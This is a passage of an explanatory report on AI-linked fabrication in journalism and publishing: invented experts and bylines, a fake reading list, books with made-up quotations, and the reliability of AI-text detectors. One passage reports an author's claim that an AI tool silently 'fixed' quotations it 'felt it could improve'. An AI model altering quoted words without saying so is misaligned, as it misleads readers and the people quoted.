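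The volume of such pitches also hurts honest beginners. In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, a desk head at a British tabloid describes "a blizzard" of them. The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, finds the problem especially worrying for editors whose job includes giving new and underrepresented writers a chance. Hune-Brown wanted to do the same, but after weeks on the Goldiee case he could not face searching the rest of his inbox for the promising writers who were probably in it. Cautious editors will now ask for a published record, which new writers don't have.

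### Experts who answer every request

Journalist-request services help reporters on deadline find experts to quote. Byline Times (2023) likens ResponseSource, a popular British service, to matchmaking. A reporter writing about flood walls might post a request for a river scientist, with a deadline that afternoon. The service sends the request to its paying subscribers, who are mostly public-relations people. They reply with an expert's name, a short biography and often a finished comment. The reporter chooses a comment and prints it, naming the expert's employer and sometimes linking to its website.

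Many companies send comments to reporters mainly to get a link to their website. Google ranks websites partly by the links they receive from reputable sites, so a link from a national newspaper can help a shop appear higher in search results. A company that sells drainage pipes would gain by sending the reporter a comment from "Dr Helen Marsh", even if she didn't exist. An employee who knows nothing about rivers can use a chatbot to write the comment in a minute, then do the same for requests about pets and pensions.

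The reporter in this example has copied the email exactly, so comparing the quotation with the email would reveal no error. The name and qualifications are wrong, and the reporter can discover this only by checking the person's identity and background.

Invented experts do not depend on language models. In 2022, the Byline Times reporter asked on ResponseSource for a personal trainer who could explain how heat affects athletes. The first reply came from "Dr Cremers", supposedly a London GP. ChatGPT came out at the end of that November, so whoever wrote as Cremers had probably started without it. *Virtual reality* (Waugh, 2025) reports that Cremers offered comments in exchange for a link to a sex-toy shop, Peaches and Screams, and that Byline Times could not find her on the medical register.

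AI has made the method faster. Laura Purkess, consumer features editor of The Sun, told Waugh that one PR person with no surname often sent three or more finished comments on virtually any subject within an hour of a request. According to the podcast Stories and Strategies, a Lithuanian PR agency sells a tool called Synapse, uncovered by Press Gazette, that automatically answers journalists' requests with quotes generated from books, podcasts and reports.

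In an investigation published in April 2025, Waugh tested some of these experts by asking for proof. "Rebecca Leigh", who worked for an essay-writing company called Academized, had commented on avocados, budgeting and business degrees. Waugh asked her for a photograph with her hand in front of her face, which was difficult to produce with image generators at the time, and she stopped replying. The company then confirmed that her name and photo were not real but maintained that the profile described one of its writers. In another case, a PR manager received a good comment from a female pastry chef, looked up her WhatsApp profile and found a photo of a man who did search-engine work for the recipe blog she supposedly ran.

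The most widely quoted was Barbara Santini, a "psychologist" linked to Peaches and Screams, whose comments had appeared in Vogue, the Telegraph and a BBC article. She was not on the British professional registers. When Press Gazette asked for her credentials, someone using her name refused and threatened to sue. Press Gazette did not say then whether she existed, but in January 2026 it said she did not. Waugh reports in *Publishers delete and amend stories based on dubious experts* (2025) that News UK, Reach and Yahoo News were among the publishers that changed or removed dozens of stories after the investigation.

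By January 2026 Press Gazette had a much longer list. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) identifies more than 50 apparently fake experts who had appeared over 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and websites. Three related companies, including MyJobQuote, a site for finding tradespeople, accounted for more than 20 of them. The list covers only people who do not seem to exist, not real people with inflated qualifications, so it understates the wider problem.

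Some witnesses are also invented. One PR campaign gave newspapers stories about lottery winners who had lost their tickets, but the winners do not appear to exist. Mediaweek describes a supposed former "royal cleaner", Anne Simmons, but Buckingham Palace has no record of her. The Times and other papers withdrew stories that quoted her.

The services try to keep such people out. Pressflow, a small British service, rejected 25 of 37 applicants in one surge because it doubted they were authentic. One was a nutritionist whose picture showed her behind what looked like a three-foot banana. *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026) reports that the American service Qwoted has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts, and blocks about 50 clients a day from signing up. Its staff look for accounts that pitch too often or comment far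 outside their field. Dan Brown of a London cleaning company, for example, had appeared more than 40 times on subjects from dishwashers to human resources. Qwoted also offered users an AI-text detector, but had to limit it because people kept revising AI-written pitches until they scored 100% human.

"Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times within months, in outlets such as Forbes, Glamour, Tom's Guide and Vice, where she advised readers on which wall colour calms a dog. Her profiles all led back to Davincified, a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits, and Waugh found no sign of her practice. Qwoted removed her in September 2026 after finding that her details were false. Press Gazette called her AI-generated in its headline, but its analysis suggests only that AI produced her photograph and much of her output. It could not verify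 that she exists.

A person who can't be found online may still be real. Press Gazette listed a dating company's spokesperson as questionable, partly because porn actresses used the same photograph. It removed her from the list after the company replied that it had not supplied the picture and that she had 14 years' experience in the business. The evidence against the experts named above is stronger, because they had a commercial reason to answer and still would not prove who they were.

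Real people can also put their names to AI-written comments. Qwoted's chief executive, Dan Simon, was surprised to hear from reporters who did not mind if a genuine expert used ChatGPT. Their view is defensible if the expert reads the comment and agrees with it, since PR staff have long drafted quotes for executives to approve. Simon's colleague Shelby Bridges described business owners who hand their accounts to an assistant, who uses ChatGPT to answer requests on any subject. A comment that the named person has never seen is a fabricated quotation, even if that person is real and has allowed the practice.

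### Publishers that invent their own writers

Inventing a writer costs a publisher almost nothing, and readers are more willing to trust an article when its writer has a name, a face and a biography. An invented writer is especially useful for product reviews, because readers assume the reviewer has tried the product. In November 2023 the news site Futurism found that Sports Illustrated had published reviews under false names with AI-generated portraits. One reviewer's biography claimed that he had spent much of his life outdoors, but his portrait was for sale on a website of AI-generated portraits.

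Sports Illustrated's publisher, the Arena Group, blamed an outside supplier, AdVon Commerce, and ended the partnership. The Arena Group passed on AdVon's assurance that humans had written and edited all the articles, under pen names meant to protect their privacy. Two people told Futurism that AI had written some of the content. According to a copy of Futurism's later investigation on downes.ca, AdVon disputed the claim that AI had written text, but not the false bylines or the AI-generated portraits. Futurism then spent months interviewing AdVon workers and reading internal documents. According to Indicator, employees said they never tried the products they reviewed, and AdVon had apparently used an AI tool to make between 10,000 and 90,000 reviews for more than 150 publishers.

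AdVon's defence would not help much even if it were true. A pen name can protect a writer's privacy without deceiving anyone about the article, but an invented biography describing a life outdoors gives readers a false reason to believe a review of camping gear. Readers had even less reason to trust reviewers who had never handled the products.

In Belgium, VRT News, part of the Flemish public broadcaster, discovered in June 2025 that Ventures Media's sites for Elle, Marie Claire and Forbes used made-up journalists with AI-generated pictures. Just under half of Marie Claire's Belgian articles so far that year carried the name "Claire De Wilde", and more than half of Elle's carried the names of two invented journalists. Ventures Media called this a limited test, which is hard to accept given how many articles carried these names.

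The company also gave conflicting explanations. An executive told VRT News that the articles were entirely AI-generated and no editor had reviewed them. The company then replaced the false names with the magazines' own and added a notice saying the editorial team had reviewed and edited the AI-generated content. Both statements can be true only if someone reviewed the articles after VRT News began asking questions.

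Clickout Media, a British-registered company, buys established websites and uses their reputations to promote online casinos. It earns money from links to casino sites, which do better on a site that Google already trusts. Critics call this "parasite SEO" (search-engine optimisation, or raising a page in search results). Waugh (2026), in *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers*, reports that Clickout took over the gaming sites The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider and is believed to have dismissed up to 20 people. Managers told some staff to reapply for jobs training AI "writers".

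One replacement was Brian Merrygold, whose biography on Videogamer called him a betting analyst and lifelong gamer. Detection tools rated his portrait, biography and articles as AI-generated. Such tools can be wrong, as Wired found, but here the staff's accounts support their results. Metacritic, a site that combines critics' scores, listed his review of the game *Resident Evil Requiem* but deleted it after people noticed signs of AI. At the time, Videogamer was still assuring readers at the top of every story that its experts spent hours testing games.

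Clickout later told Press Gazette that it uses "AI-assisted content where appropriate" with human checks. In September 2026 Futurism reported that Brown Brothers Media, which owns Space Daily and the lifestyle site VegOut, had laid off dozens of writers and in effect replaced them with AI. Justin Brown of the company conceded that before May 2026 some bylines "did not identify real people", that some credentials were false, and that this was wrong. One Space Daily article from April opened with the model's statement that it now had all its verified sources.

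The company now puts collective work under names such as "VegOut Editorial Team". Futurism found that this byline still appears on personal essays and that the articles seem to be fully AI-generated. A team byline suits a news summary, but a personal essay describes someone's experience, so it is still false if nobody had that experience.

### Real names on other people's articles

A publisher can also use a real person's name. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter for Cleveland's Plain Dealer, found that the paper's website, Cleveland.com, had published a story under her byline while she was on her honeymoon. "I did not write or review a word of it," she posted on X. The site removed her name and added a note that it had been there in error. It now credits the story to its Express Desk, which uses AI tools to help produce articles that staff then review. AI therefore probably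 helped produce the story, though the note does not mention it. There is no evidence that anyone used her name on purpose.

Clickout's case is harder to defend because it happened twice. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, reports that Ben Touati, who wrote in German for Esports Insider, used AI for research but refused to let it write his articles. He left the company's training video on "humanising" AI text running without watching it. Clickout cut off his access on March 9, 2026, and his job ended two weeks later. On May 26 he found articles on the site under his name that he had not written. Someone had published them on consecutive days, before working hours, and odd tags in the text convinced him that AI had produced them.

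Touati filed a claim under European data-protection law on June 2, and Clickout moved the articles to another byline. In July, 28 casino articles appeared under his name, with headlines about credit-card casinos and online baccarat. Their dates show only when they were last updated, so some may be based on older work of his, but every update came after Clickout had locked him out. Touati had written gambling copy before and had been glad to leave it for journalism, so readers who look up his work now get a false idea of his career.

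Some sites borrow far more famous names. Columbia Journalism Review found that the website Sriwijaya News credited dozens of articles a day to the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour, on everything from soccer to the price of Bitcoin. One of them, about American opinion on Israel, contained made-up quotes. The number of articles makes that fraud easy to spot, but five articles by a little-known games writer look entirely normal, and only Touati was likely to notice them.

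### Personas that readers know are AI

Labelling a persona as AI stops readers from being deceived into thinking a person wrote the article, but it may still leave them with nobody to hold responsible. Alberto Puliafito made this objection in November 2026 in The Fix, a publication about the media business, as quoted in *Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026). His example is "Dr." Aria Bloom, a fictional reporter who no longer has the title and is now called an "AI Research Agent". Puliafito complains that she still wears a "synthetic lab coat" and that nobody behind her is named.

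The new label corrects two false claims, that Bloom is a person and that she earned a doctorate. Puliafito is right that the label does not identify anyone who checked the work. But newspapers have long published unsigned editorials, and readers know that the editor is responsible for them. A labelled persona could work the same way if the publisher named the responsible editor beside it.

Consent and labelling can also make imitating a real person acceptable. In 2024 the London Standard used AI to write an exhibition review in the style of its art critic Brian Sewell, who had died in 2015. TheWrap reports that the paper presented it openly in an issue about AI, with the approval of Sewell's estate. The review dismissed the National Gallery's Van Gogh show as "yet another insipid exercise in sentimental hagiography". Readers of that issue knew that Sewell had never seen the show, but anyone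 who copies the line without the label creates a fabricated quotation.

Some publishers have gone beyond single personas. The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* covers five outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI agents to report, edit and publish. Agents have also begun to apply for freelance work. When Pete Pachal's newsletter The Media Copilot advertised for a writer, at least five agents applied. In *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, Pachal (2026) reports that at least four of them said up front that they were not people. He found that they wrote better than one might expect but struggled to report because sources ignored them. Without interviews, an agent has to take its quotations from already published material.

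## Books and syndicated supplements

An editor who doubts an article can ask the writer for notes, records or phone numbers, as Furedi did when Margaux Blanchard pitched him a story about the town of Gravemont. Books and syndicated newspaper supplements often reach print without anyone asking for such evidence. A publisher trusts its author, and a newspaper trusts the company that sold it the supplement, so the writer may be the only person who had a chance to check the text against its sources.

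### The "Heat Index"

Newspapers have long bought comic strips, puzzles and columns from syndicates, companies that sell the same material to many papers. Some syndicates also sell whole supplements, ready to print. These suit a newspaper that wants extra pages without paying its own reporters to fill them. If the business side places the order, the pages can run without a news editor reading them.

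"Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer" was a syndicated, ad-supported supplement that went to a number of newspapers and contained nothing about local culture or events, according to The Pitch's *Generative AI doesn't have real books to recommend for your summer* (2025). Hershberger (2025), in *Newspapers Run Fake Summer Reading List*, reports that the Philadelphia Inquirer ran it on May 15, 2025, and the Chicago Sun-Times on May 18. Only five of the 15 books on its summer reading list were real, according to MediaPost's *Newspapers Run AI-Written Book Section That Lists Nonexistent Titles*.

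The list attributed invented books to real, well-known novelists. It credited Isabel Allende with *Tidewater* and Rebecca Makkai with *Boiling Point*, supposedly about a climate activist. It also credited Min Jin Lee, who wrote *Pachinko*, with *Nightshade Market*. Lee replied on X that she had not written a novel called that and would not be writing one, according to Book and Film Globe's *These Aren't the Books You're Looking For*. A model can invent a title for a famous novelist as easily as it can invent a quotation, and a plot summary about the novelist's usual subjects makes the title convincing.

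Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, compiled the list using AI for research and did not check the results. He admitted this in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025), adding, "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious." According to Literary Hub, he said that he sometimes used AI for background but always checked the material first, which was evidently not true of this supplement. Book and Film Globe reports that he had also used AI for other parts of the supplement.

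Buscaglia's text went to King Features, a syndicate owned by the media company Hearst. King Features supplied the finished section to newspapers. The Sun-Times circulation department licensed it, according to a company statement quoted by Popverse, and the newspaper distributed it with its Sunday print and electronic editions. The newsroom did not create or approve the section.

Anyone who handled the list could have exposed the fabricated titles by looking up a few in a bookseller's catalogue. King Features had the best opportunity and the clearest duty to check, because it was selling the text as finished work. The circulation department, whose job is to deliver newspapers, had less reason to look. The list had already been out in Philadelphia for three days when the Sun-Times printed it.

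Tribune Chronicle's *Fictional fiction* (2025) reports that King Features fired Buscaglia. The Sun-Times apologised but stressed that the section was "not editorial content". That explains how the list got past the newsroom, but it is a poor excuse to offer readers, who found a books guide in their Sunday paper and had every reason to think the paper vouched for it. The Inquirer also distanced itself from the list.

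A syndicate spreads an error further than a single newspaper can, because every subscribing newspaper prints the same page. A made-up novel is one of the easiest false attributions to catch, since someone will eventually try to buy it, but a made-up sentence in a real book is much harder to notice.

### Who checks a nonfiction book

Several people usually edit a nonfiction book. One editor works on the argument and structure, a copy editor corrects the grammar and looks for inconsistencies, and a proofreader catches typing errors. Any of them may query a suspicious claim, but comparing the text with each source is the job of a fact-checker, which many books don't have.

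Publishers have no contractual obligation to check facts, according to Paul Bogaards, a longtime publicity executive at the publisher Knopf who now runs his own firm. They generally won't pay for fact-checking, though they sometimes encourage authors to hire a checker at their own expense. Contracts commonly require the author to promise that the book's statements of fact are true or based on reasonable research.

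The obvious reason is the time that checking takes. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, for example, has more than 400 citations. At ten minutes each, the citations alone would take about 67 hours, and a full check would also cover every claim without a citation. Checking only the quotations would take far less time and would probably have caught the false ones in that book.

Northeastern Global News (2026) reports that publishers have become more vulnerable to AI errors because of shrinking editorial resources and what New York Magazine called a largely honor-based approach to checking. Stephanie Young, who teaches English at Northeastern University, told the site that much editorial work now happens earlier in the publishing process. Presumably that leaves more of it to authors and the people they hire.

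An honor system gives no protection against a quotation that a chatbot invented and the author believes is real. It made some sense before language models, because inventing a quotation generally required dishonesty and most authors are honest.

Publishers have also worried about AI-written prose. *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the New York Times story that exposed Rosenbaum's book, mentions that Hachette withdrew a forthcoming horror novel in 2026 amid allegations that its author had used AI to draft it. Screening every manuscript for AI prose could still miss a false quotation in a chapter the author wrote unaided.

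### *The Future of Truth*

Rosenbaum runs the Sustainable Media Center, a nonprofit, and spent about four years on a book about what AI does to truth. Kirkus Reviews reports that Matt Holt, an imprint of BenBella Books, published it in May 2026. Simon & Schuster distributed it. The Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa wrote the foreword, several prominent journalists endorsed the book, and Wired ran an excerpt. People who write forewords and endorsements don't normally check quotations, so their support was not evidence that anyone had checked the ones in this book.

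On Sunday, May 17, five days after the book came out, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the New York Times, phoned Rosenbaum. Mullin had emailed to ask for the source of one quotation, which the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Because the researcher was anonymous, only Rosenbaum could show where the quotation came from.

The Times examined sections of the book and found more than half a dozen quotations that were fake or credited to the wrong source. It checked the quotations with the people they were attributed to.

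| Person quoted | What the book printed | What the person told the Times |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A passage comparing an AI model to a mirror, "ultimately empty behind the surface" | She never said it |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotations from her book *How Emotions Are Made* | They are not in the book, and they are wrong |
| Meredith Broussard, New York University professor | A quotation from her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | The words are hers, but from a 2023 radio interview |
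| Lee McIntyre, research fellow at Boston University | A two-part quotation about the strategic use of falsehood | He did not say the second part verbatim |

McIntyre said that the ideas were consistent with his work and that the sentence would probably have been fine without quotation marks. Two of the supposed quotations from Barrett, however, contradicted her work. The book quoted her as saying that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth", but she told the Times that emotions are not reactions at all. It also quoted her as describing people integrating "emotional and social signals", but in her view no such signals exist, because the brain gives signals their emotional or social meaning.

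On Monday night Rosenbaum conceded that the book contained "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes". He took responsibility and pointed out that he had disclosed his use of ChatGPT and Claude in the acknowledgments. The Times put the story on its front page the next day. Organisers cancelled events, and one podcast dropped an episode it had already recorded.

Rosenbaum later put the number at 26, up from the initial handful. *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), the page for a podcast interview, gives a count of about 20 AI-fabricated quotes, which some 30 people who worked on the book had missed. The larger figure may include real words with the wrong source, like Broussard's, but neither count comes with a list. Both are well above the number the Times found in the sections it examined.

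### Did the AI "fix" real quotations?

Rosenbaum maintained in Fortune in October that he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. He said that during 15 months of editing, the AI "fixed" some quotes that "it felt it could improve".

AI tools do reword quotations, and McIntyre's, which is half real, looks like an example. Rewording explains the other cases less well. Broussard's words were correct and only the source was wrong. The false Barrett quotations discuss what young people mean when they say something "feels true", which suits Rosenbaum's chapter about teenagers and social media suspiciously well. An editing tool could have mangled a real sentence of Barrett's that badly, but a model more likely wrote new ones to fit the chapter. Swisher's passage about AI, in a chapter on AI lies, raises the same suspicion.

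Rosenbaum's essay also contains a better explanation for these errors. He recalls that AI searches gave him dead links, false DOIs (the codes that identify academic papers) and quotations with no source, all of which he considered easy to spot. So the tools were already inventing quotations during his research, and he removed those he recognised. He concedes that errors which "read cleanly" survived. Some of them had probably been false from the start.

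Earlier drafts could show whether a tool reworded a real quotation during editing. If it did, a draft from before that change should contain the original words. If the false version is already in the first draft that includes the passage, editing was not the cause. Either way, somebody had to give the text to the tool and accept the result, so "the AI fixed it" is at best a partial explanation.

The five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes show that people worked hard on the text, but they are weaker evidence of care than they seem. Rosenbaum says that editors and proofreaders challenged citations, which may have removed other errors. But an editor who queries a quotation often has to rely on the author's answer, and the author may be checking it against notes that contain the same false words. If anyone edits with AI, each round also adds a risk, because the AI can alter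 a quotation that was correct in an earlier round, so someone has to check the quotations after the last change.

One passage in the Fortune essay suggests that the habit is hard to break. To clarify OpenAI's position on truth, Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT rather than the company, and he printed the answer as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The quotation may be exact, but a chatbot's reply is not a statement of its maker's position.

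Rosenbaum's repair was more thorough. According to Harbinger, he paid for a page-by-page fix and republished the book as a revised edition with "Truth 2.0" on the cover. He confirmed Swisher's new quotation with her by text. He now advises people to open every link that an AI tool supplies and confirm that the exact words are on the page. He deserves credit for paying for the check, though it is telling that the author had to, and that it happened only after publication. Unlike a correction on a website, the revised edition doesn't fix the copies people already own, which still contain Barrett's supposed views on truth.

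### The dispute over Matt Goodwin's book

Two months before the Rosenbaum affair, similar accusations arose in Britain about *Suicide of a Nation: Immigration, Islam, Identity*. Its author, Matt Goodwin, is a former professor and a presenter on the television channel GB News who had just lost a by-election as a candidate for the party Reform UK. The book came out on March 16, 2026. Within a week, the left-wing commentator Andy Twelves wrote that he had found a "huge amount" of apparently false quotes and misread data in the first five chapters, according to *Matt Goodwin's New Anti-Immigration Book 'Based on AI Hallucinations'* (Sheera, 2026). He thought they were AI hallucinations. Left Foot Forward (2026) reports that the disputed quotations include some credited to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the Roman statesman Cicero.

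Goodwin's book gives readers few sources to check. Wright (2026), in *MattGPT*, counts 12 references, five of them to Goodwin's own work. Some of the web addresses in the references contain the word ChatGPT, which Columbia Journalism Review treats as a sign that the errors may have come from ChatGPT.

A tag with ChatGPT's name in a link suggests that someone found the page through the chatbot, because links copied from ChatGPT can carry one. The page may still be reliable, and the tag is no evidence about a quotation elsewhere in the book. False quotations from famous dead people circulated long before language models, and an author could copy one from a website of inspiring sayings. Cicero wrote in Latin, and translators word the same sentence differently, so failing to find the quotation attributed to him is weaker evidence than Barrett's flat denial about her own book.

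Goodwin could answer the charge by giving the page on which Hayek or Cicero wrote the words, but his reported replies concern other things. *Reform's Matt Goodwin admits using AI to help write his new book* (The Independent, 2026) reports that he defended using AI to obtain datasets as long as the author cross-checks them with the original sources. That rule is reasonable for data, and applying it to quotations would have exposed any invented ones. He also thanked "Lefties & Losers" for making the book the second biggest in Britain, a claim that *MattGPT* (Barth's Notes, 2026) traces to an Amazon ranking. *Matt Goodwin and Andy Twelves caught in fiery clash* (Siddell, 2026) reports that he complained in a televised argument with Twelves that publishing was full of "woke activists and sensitivity readers". Sensitivity readers look for passages that may offend, so this complaint does not address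 whether the quotations are real.

Much of the criticism came from Goodwin's political opponents, who would have disliked the book anyway. But The American Conservative, which shares his alarm about immigration, also called the affair a "blunder" and complained that it had given his critics an excuse to avoid his argument. The allegation that the book contains false quotations is plausible and easy to test, though it is less certain that ChatGPT invented them.

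### Books sold under another author's name

The "Heat Index" credited novelists with books that did not exist. A related problem in online bookshops is that some people sell books under the names of authors who had nothing to do with them. This is easy to do because a language model can supply the text, and self-publishing lets a seller upload a file and a cover without an editor seeing them.

Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, complained in August 2023 that Amazon was selling several books under her name that she had not written. She believed that AI had generated them. Some also appeared on her profile on Goodreads, Amazon's site for readers. When she asked Amazon to remove the books, it asked for trademark registrations for her name, which she, like most authors, did not have. She could not use copyright either, because it protects only what an author has written.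 Amazon removed the books after her complaint attracted wide attention, which a lesser-known author could not count on getting.

In September 2023, Amazon began requiring self-publishers to disclose when a book contained AI-generated text and limited them to three new titles a day. The disclosure rule relies on sellers' honesty, and someone who lies about a book's author would probably also lie about using AI. The limit prevents the most extreme mass uploading but still allows one account to publish more than a thousand books a year. Neither measure checks whether the name on the cover belongs to the person who uploaded the file.

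Other sellers put the real author's name in the title instead, which is harder to call false. In *A Slop Publisher Sold a Ripoff of My Book on Amazon*, Cox describes buying a $4.99 "Summary of Joseph Cox's Dark Wire" that condensed each chapter of his book, which had taken him years to research, into a few pages. He suspected that AI had written it but could not be sure. The title does not say that Cox wrote the summary, though a hurried buyer might assume that he had at least approved it. A reporter who quoted it could easily do what Vandermeersch did and print a summary's wording as the author's own.

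## How common the problem is in newspapers

The known cases can't show how often newspapers print false attributions. Calculating a rate requires counts of both faulty articles and all articles, and a list of scandals provides neither. The entries also vary in size. One on Press Gazette's list concerns a single quotation, while another, which Tobitt added in October 2026, covers almost 100 articles under seven invented bylines that OpenAI traced to ChatGPT accounts in Iran.

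Errors fixed without a published correction don't appear in such a list. Columbia Journalism Review reports that writers at the newspaper group McClatchy missed a mistake in an article produced with an AI system, and that someone later removed the line containing it without publishing a correction. The company maintained that its journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and said an editor had removed the line because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from.

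### How many articles show signs of AI

A better method is to start from a large collection of ordinary articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, meaning some passages looked machine-written and others human. Together, the two groups made up 9.1% of the collection, or 17,059 articles.

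The rate varied a great deal.

| Articles | Share flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Owned by Boone Newsmedia or CherryRoad Media | Over 15% each |
| Owned by Hearst or Nash Holdings | Under 1% each |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
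| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |

The gap between small and large newspapers comes mainly from a minority of heavy users. Among the 750 smaller papers with known circulation, the average paper had 8.5% of its articles flagged, but the median was 2.9%. For the 24 large papers, the average was 5.0% and the median 1.8%. The difference was significant in a test that compares averages, but not in one less sensitive to extreme papers. Individual writers differ just as much, and only 1,453 of the 34,608 in the collection had any flagged articles.

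Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of other articles that summer at the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives, rather than staff columnists.

The share of a newspaper group's articles flagged for AI use doesn't reliably show its risk of false attributions. Hearst's share was under 1%, yet its syndicate King Features supplied the "Heat Index", which included ten invented books. Pangram flagged 81% of the weather reports at Advance Publications, but this is fairly harmless because Advance discloses its AI use for them and weather reports rarely quote anyone.

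Disclosure was unusual elsewhere. Russell and colleagues found AI disclosures in only seven of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only 14 of the newspapers had a public AI policy that they could find. Two of those, the New York Post and the Michigan Daily, prohibit AI-generated content, so either someone broke the rule or the detector was wrong. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 still gives an earlier count of five disclosures in 100 articles.

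The 9.1% comes from about a quarter of the 6,175 newspaper websites the researchers started with, so it is not a figure for the whole American press. They dropped the other sites mostly because those had no working news feed. The figure is also more than a year old and probably too low by now. On their website, AI News Audit (2025), the researchers have added articles up to June 12, 2026 and rescored the collection with a newer version of Pangram, but the update log gives no new overall share.

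Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, found that the detected share of AI writing in economics papers rose sharply in 2025. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in 35% of the English-language web pages in its July 2026 sample that were dated after ChatGPT's release. Those pages include shops and blogs as well as news, so the figure can't replace the 9.1%. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) set out to measure AI-generated text in Turkish news, where earlier research had relied mostly on interviews with journalists.

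### How a detector reaches its verdict

Developers train most AI detectors on many texts labeled as written by either people or language models. The program adjusts itself until it can tell the two apart, much as a spam filter does. It then gives each new article a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the article if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more AI text.

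The AI detector Pangram divides a long article into segments, scores each one and combines the results, so it can label an article as a mix of human and AI writing. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in June 2026, GPTZero relies on how predictable the word choices are and how much that predictability varies through the text. A language model's prose is often more evenly predictable than a person's.

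The reliability of the 9.1% figure depends mostly on how often Pangram flags human writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) puts that rate at 0.08% for news. Jabarian and Imas declared no financial interest in the result, but they tested only 300 human-written articles, and 0.08% of 300 is less than one article. The rate equals one flag in 1,200, probably because they scored the same 300 articles with thresholds set for four different language models. A sample of 300 articles is too small to rule out a true rate of 1%.

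In a larger check, Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. It flagged five (0.10%), including any it labelled mixed. Counting mixed labels matters because *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found many more false alarms from Pangram when it included them. Pangram also did well in Epoch AI's test, where it labelled none of 495 human passages as AI or mixed.

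Russell and colleagues calculated a range of false-alarm rates from those opinion pieces, with a top value of 0.23%. At that rate, about 430 of the 17,059 flags would be wrong. False alarms therefore can't explain most of the 9.1%, unless the detector performs much worse on local news than on opinion pieces.

The study has a conflict of interest, though. Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* places four of the study's eight authors at Pangram, which sells the detector and benefits if people think undisclosed AI is common and Pangram can find it. The study did compare Pangram with a competitor, GPTZero. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had labeled human, but to only 392 of 500 that Pangram had labeled AI-generated. If GPTZero was right about the other 108, the true share of AI-generated articles is lower, though still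 far from zero.

### When an editor should believe a flag

Even with a false-alarm rate as low as 0.08%, the chance that a flag is right depends on how much of the text being screened is AI-written. Suppose a newspaper group screens 100,000 articles with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written ones. The 90% is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because Epoch AI found that Pangram caught every AI passage written from a simple prompt and missed 10% of those in which the model had imitated a particular author's style.

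If 9% of the 100,000 articles are AI-written, the detector catches 8,100 of those 9,000. It also flags 0.08% of the 91,000 human articles, or about 73, so about 99% of the flags are correct. If only 0.1% are AI-written, the detector catches 90 of 100 but also flags about 80 of the 99,900 human articles. Only 53% of the flags are then correct, so nearly half of the writers the group questions are innocent. The last two rows of the table show the results if the false-alarm rate is really 1%.

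| Share that is AI-written | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.08% | 8,100 | 73 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| 9% | 1% | 8,100 | 910 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

Kevin Edwards, the opinion editor who was fooled by an invented columnist in April 2026, wrote in the Mississippi Free Press that AI detectors "aren't very reliable". That is too harsh on the best current detectors, but fair to some others. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, measured a false-alarm rate of 9.24% for Originality.ai, a competitor of their company. At that rate, about half the flags would be wrong even if 9% of articles were AI-written. Epoch AI's more recent figure for Originality.ai was 4%.

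Edwards went back through recent columns from new authors and found "a raft" of AI-generated ones under false names, so the share of AI text in his inbox was probably far above 0.1%. A flag there would therefore have been a good reason to ask the columnist some questions, though it could not have shown that the name was false, as the mismatched invoice did. Pew Research Center similarly treats detector results as useful for totals over many pages but not as definitive for any single page.

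### How many flagged articles contain errors

To compare accuracy, Russell and colleagues reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written, excluding those it had labelled mixed. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones. They counted factual inaccuracies in both groups as hallucinations, so a reporter's ordinary mistake would count too.

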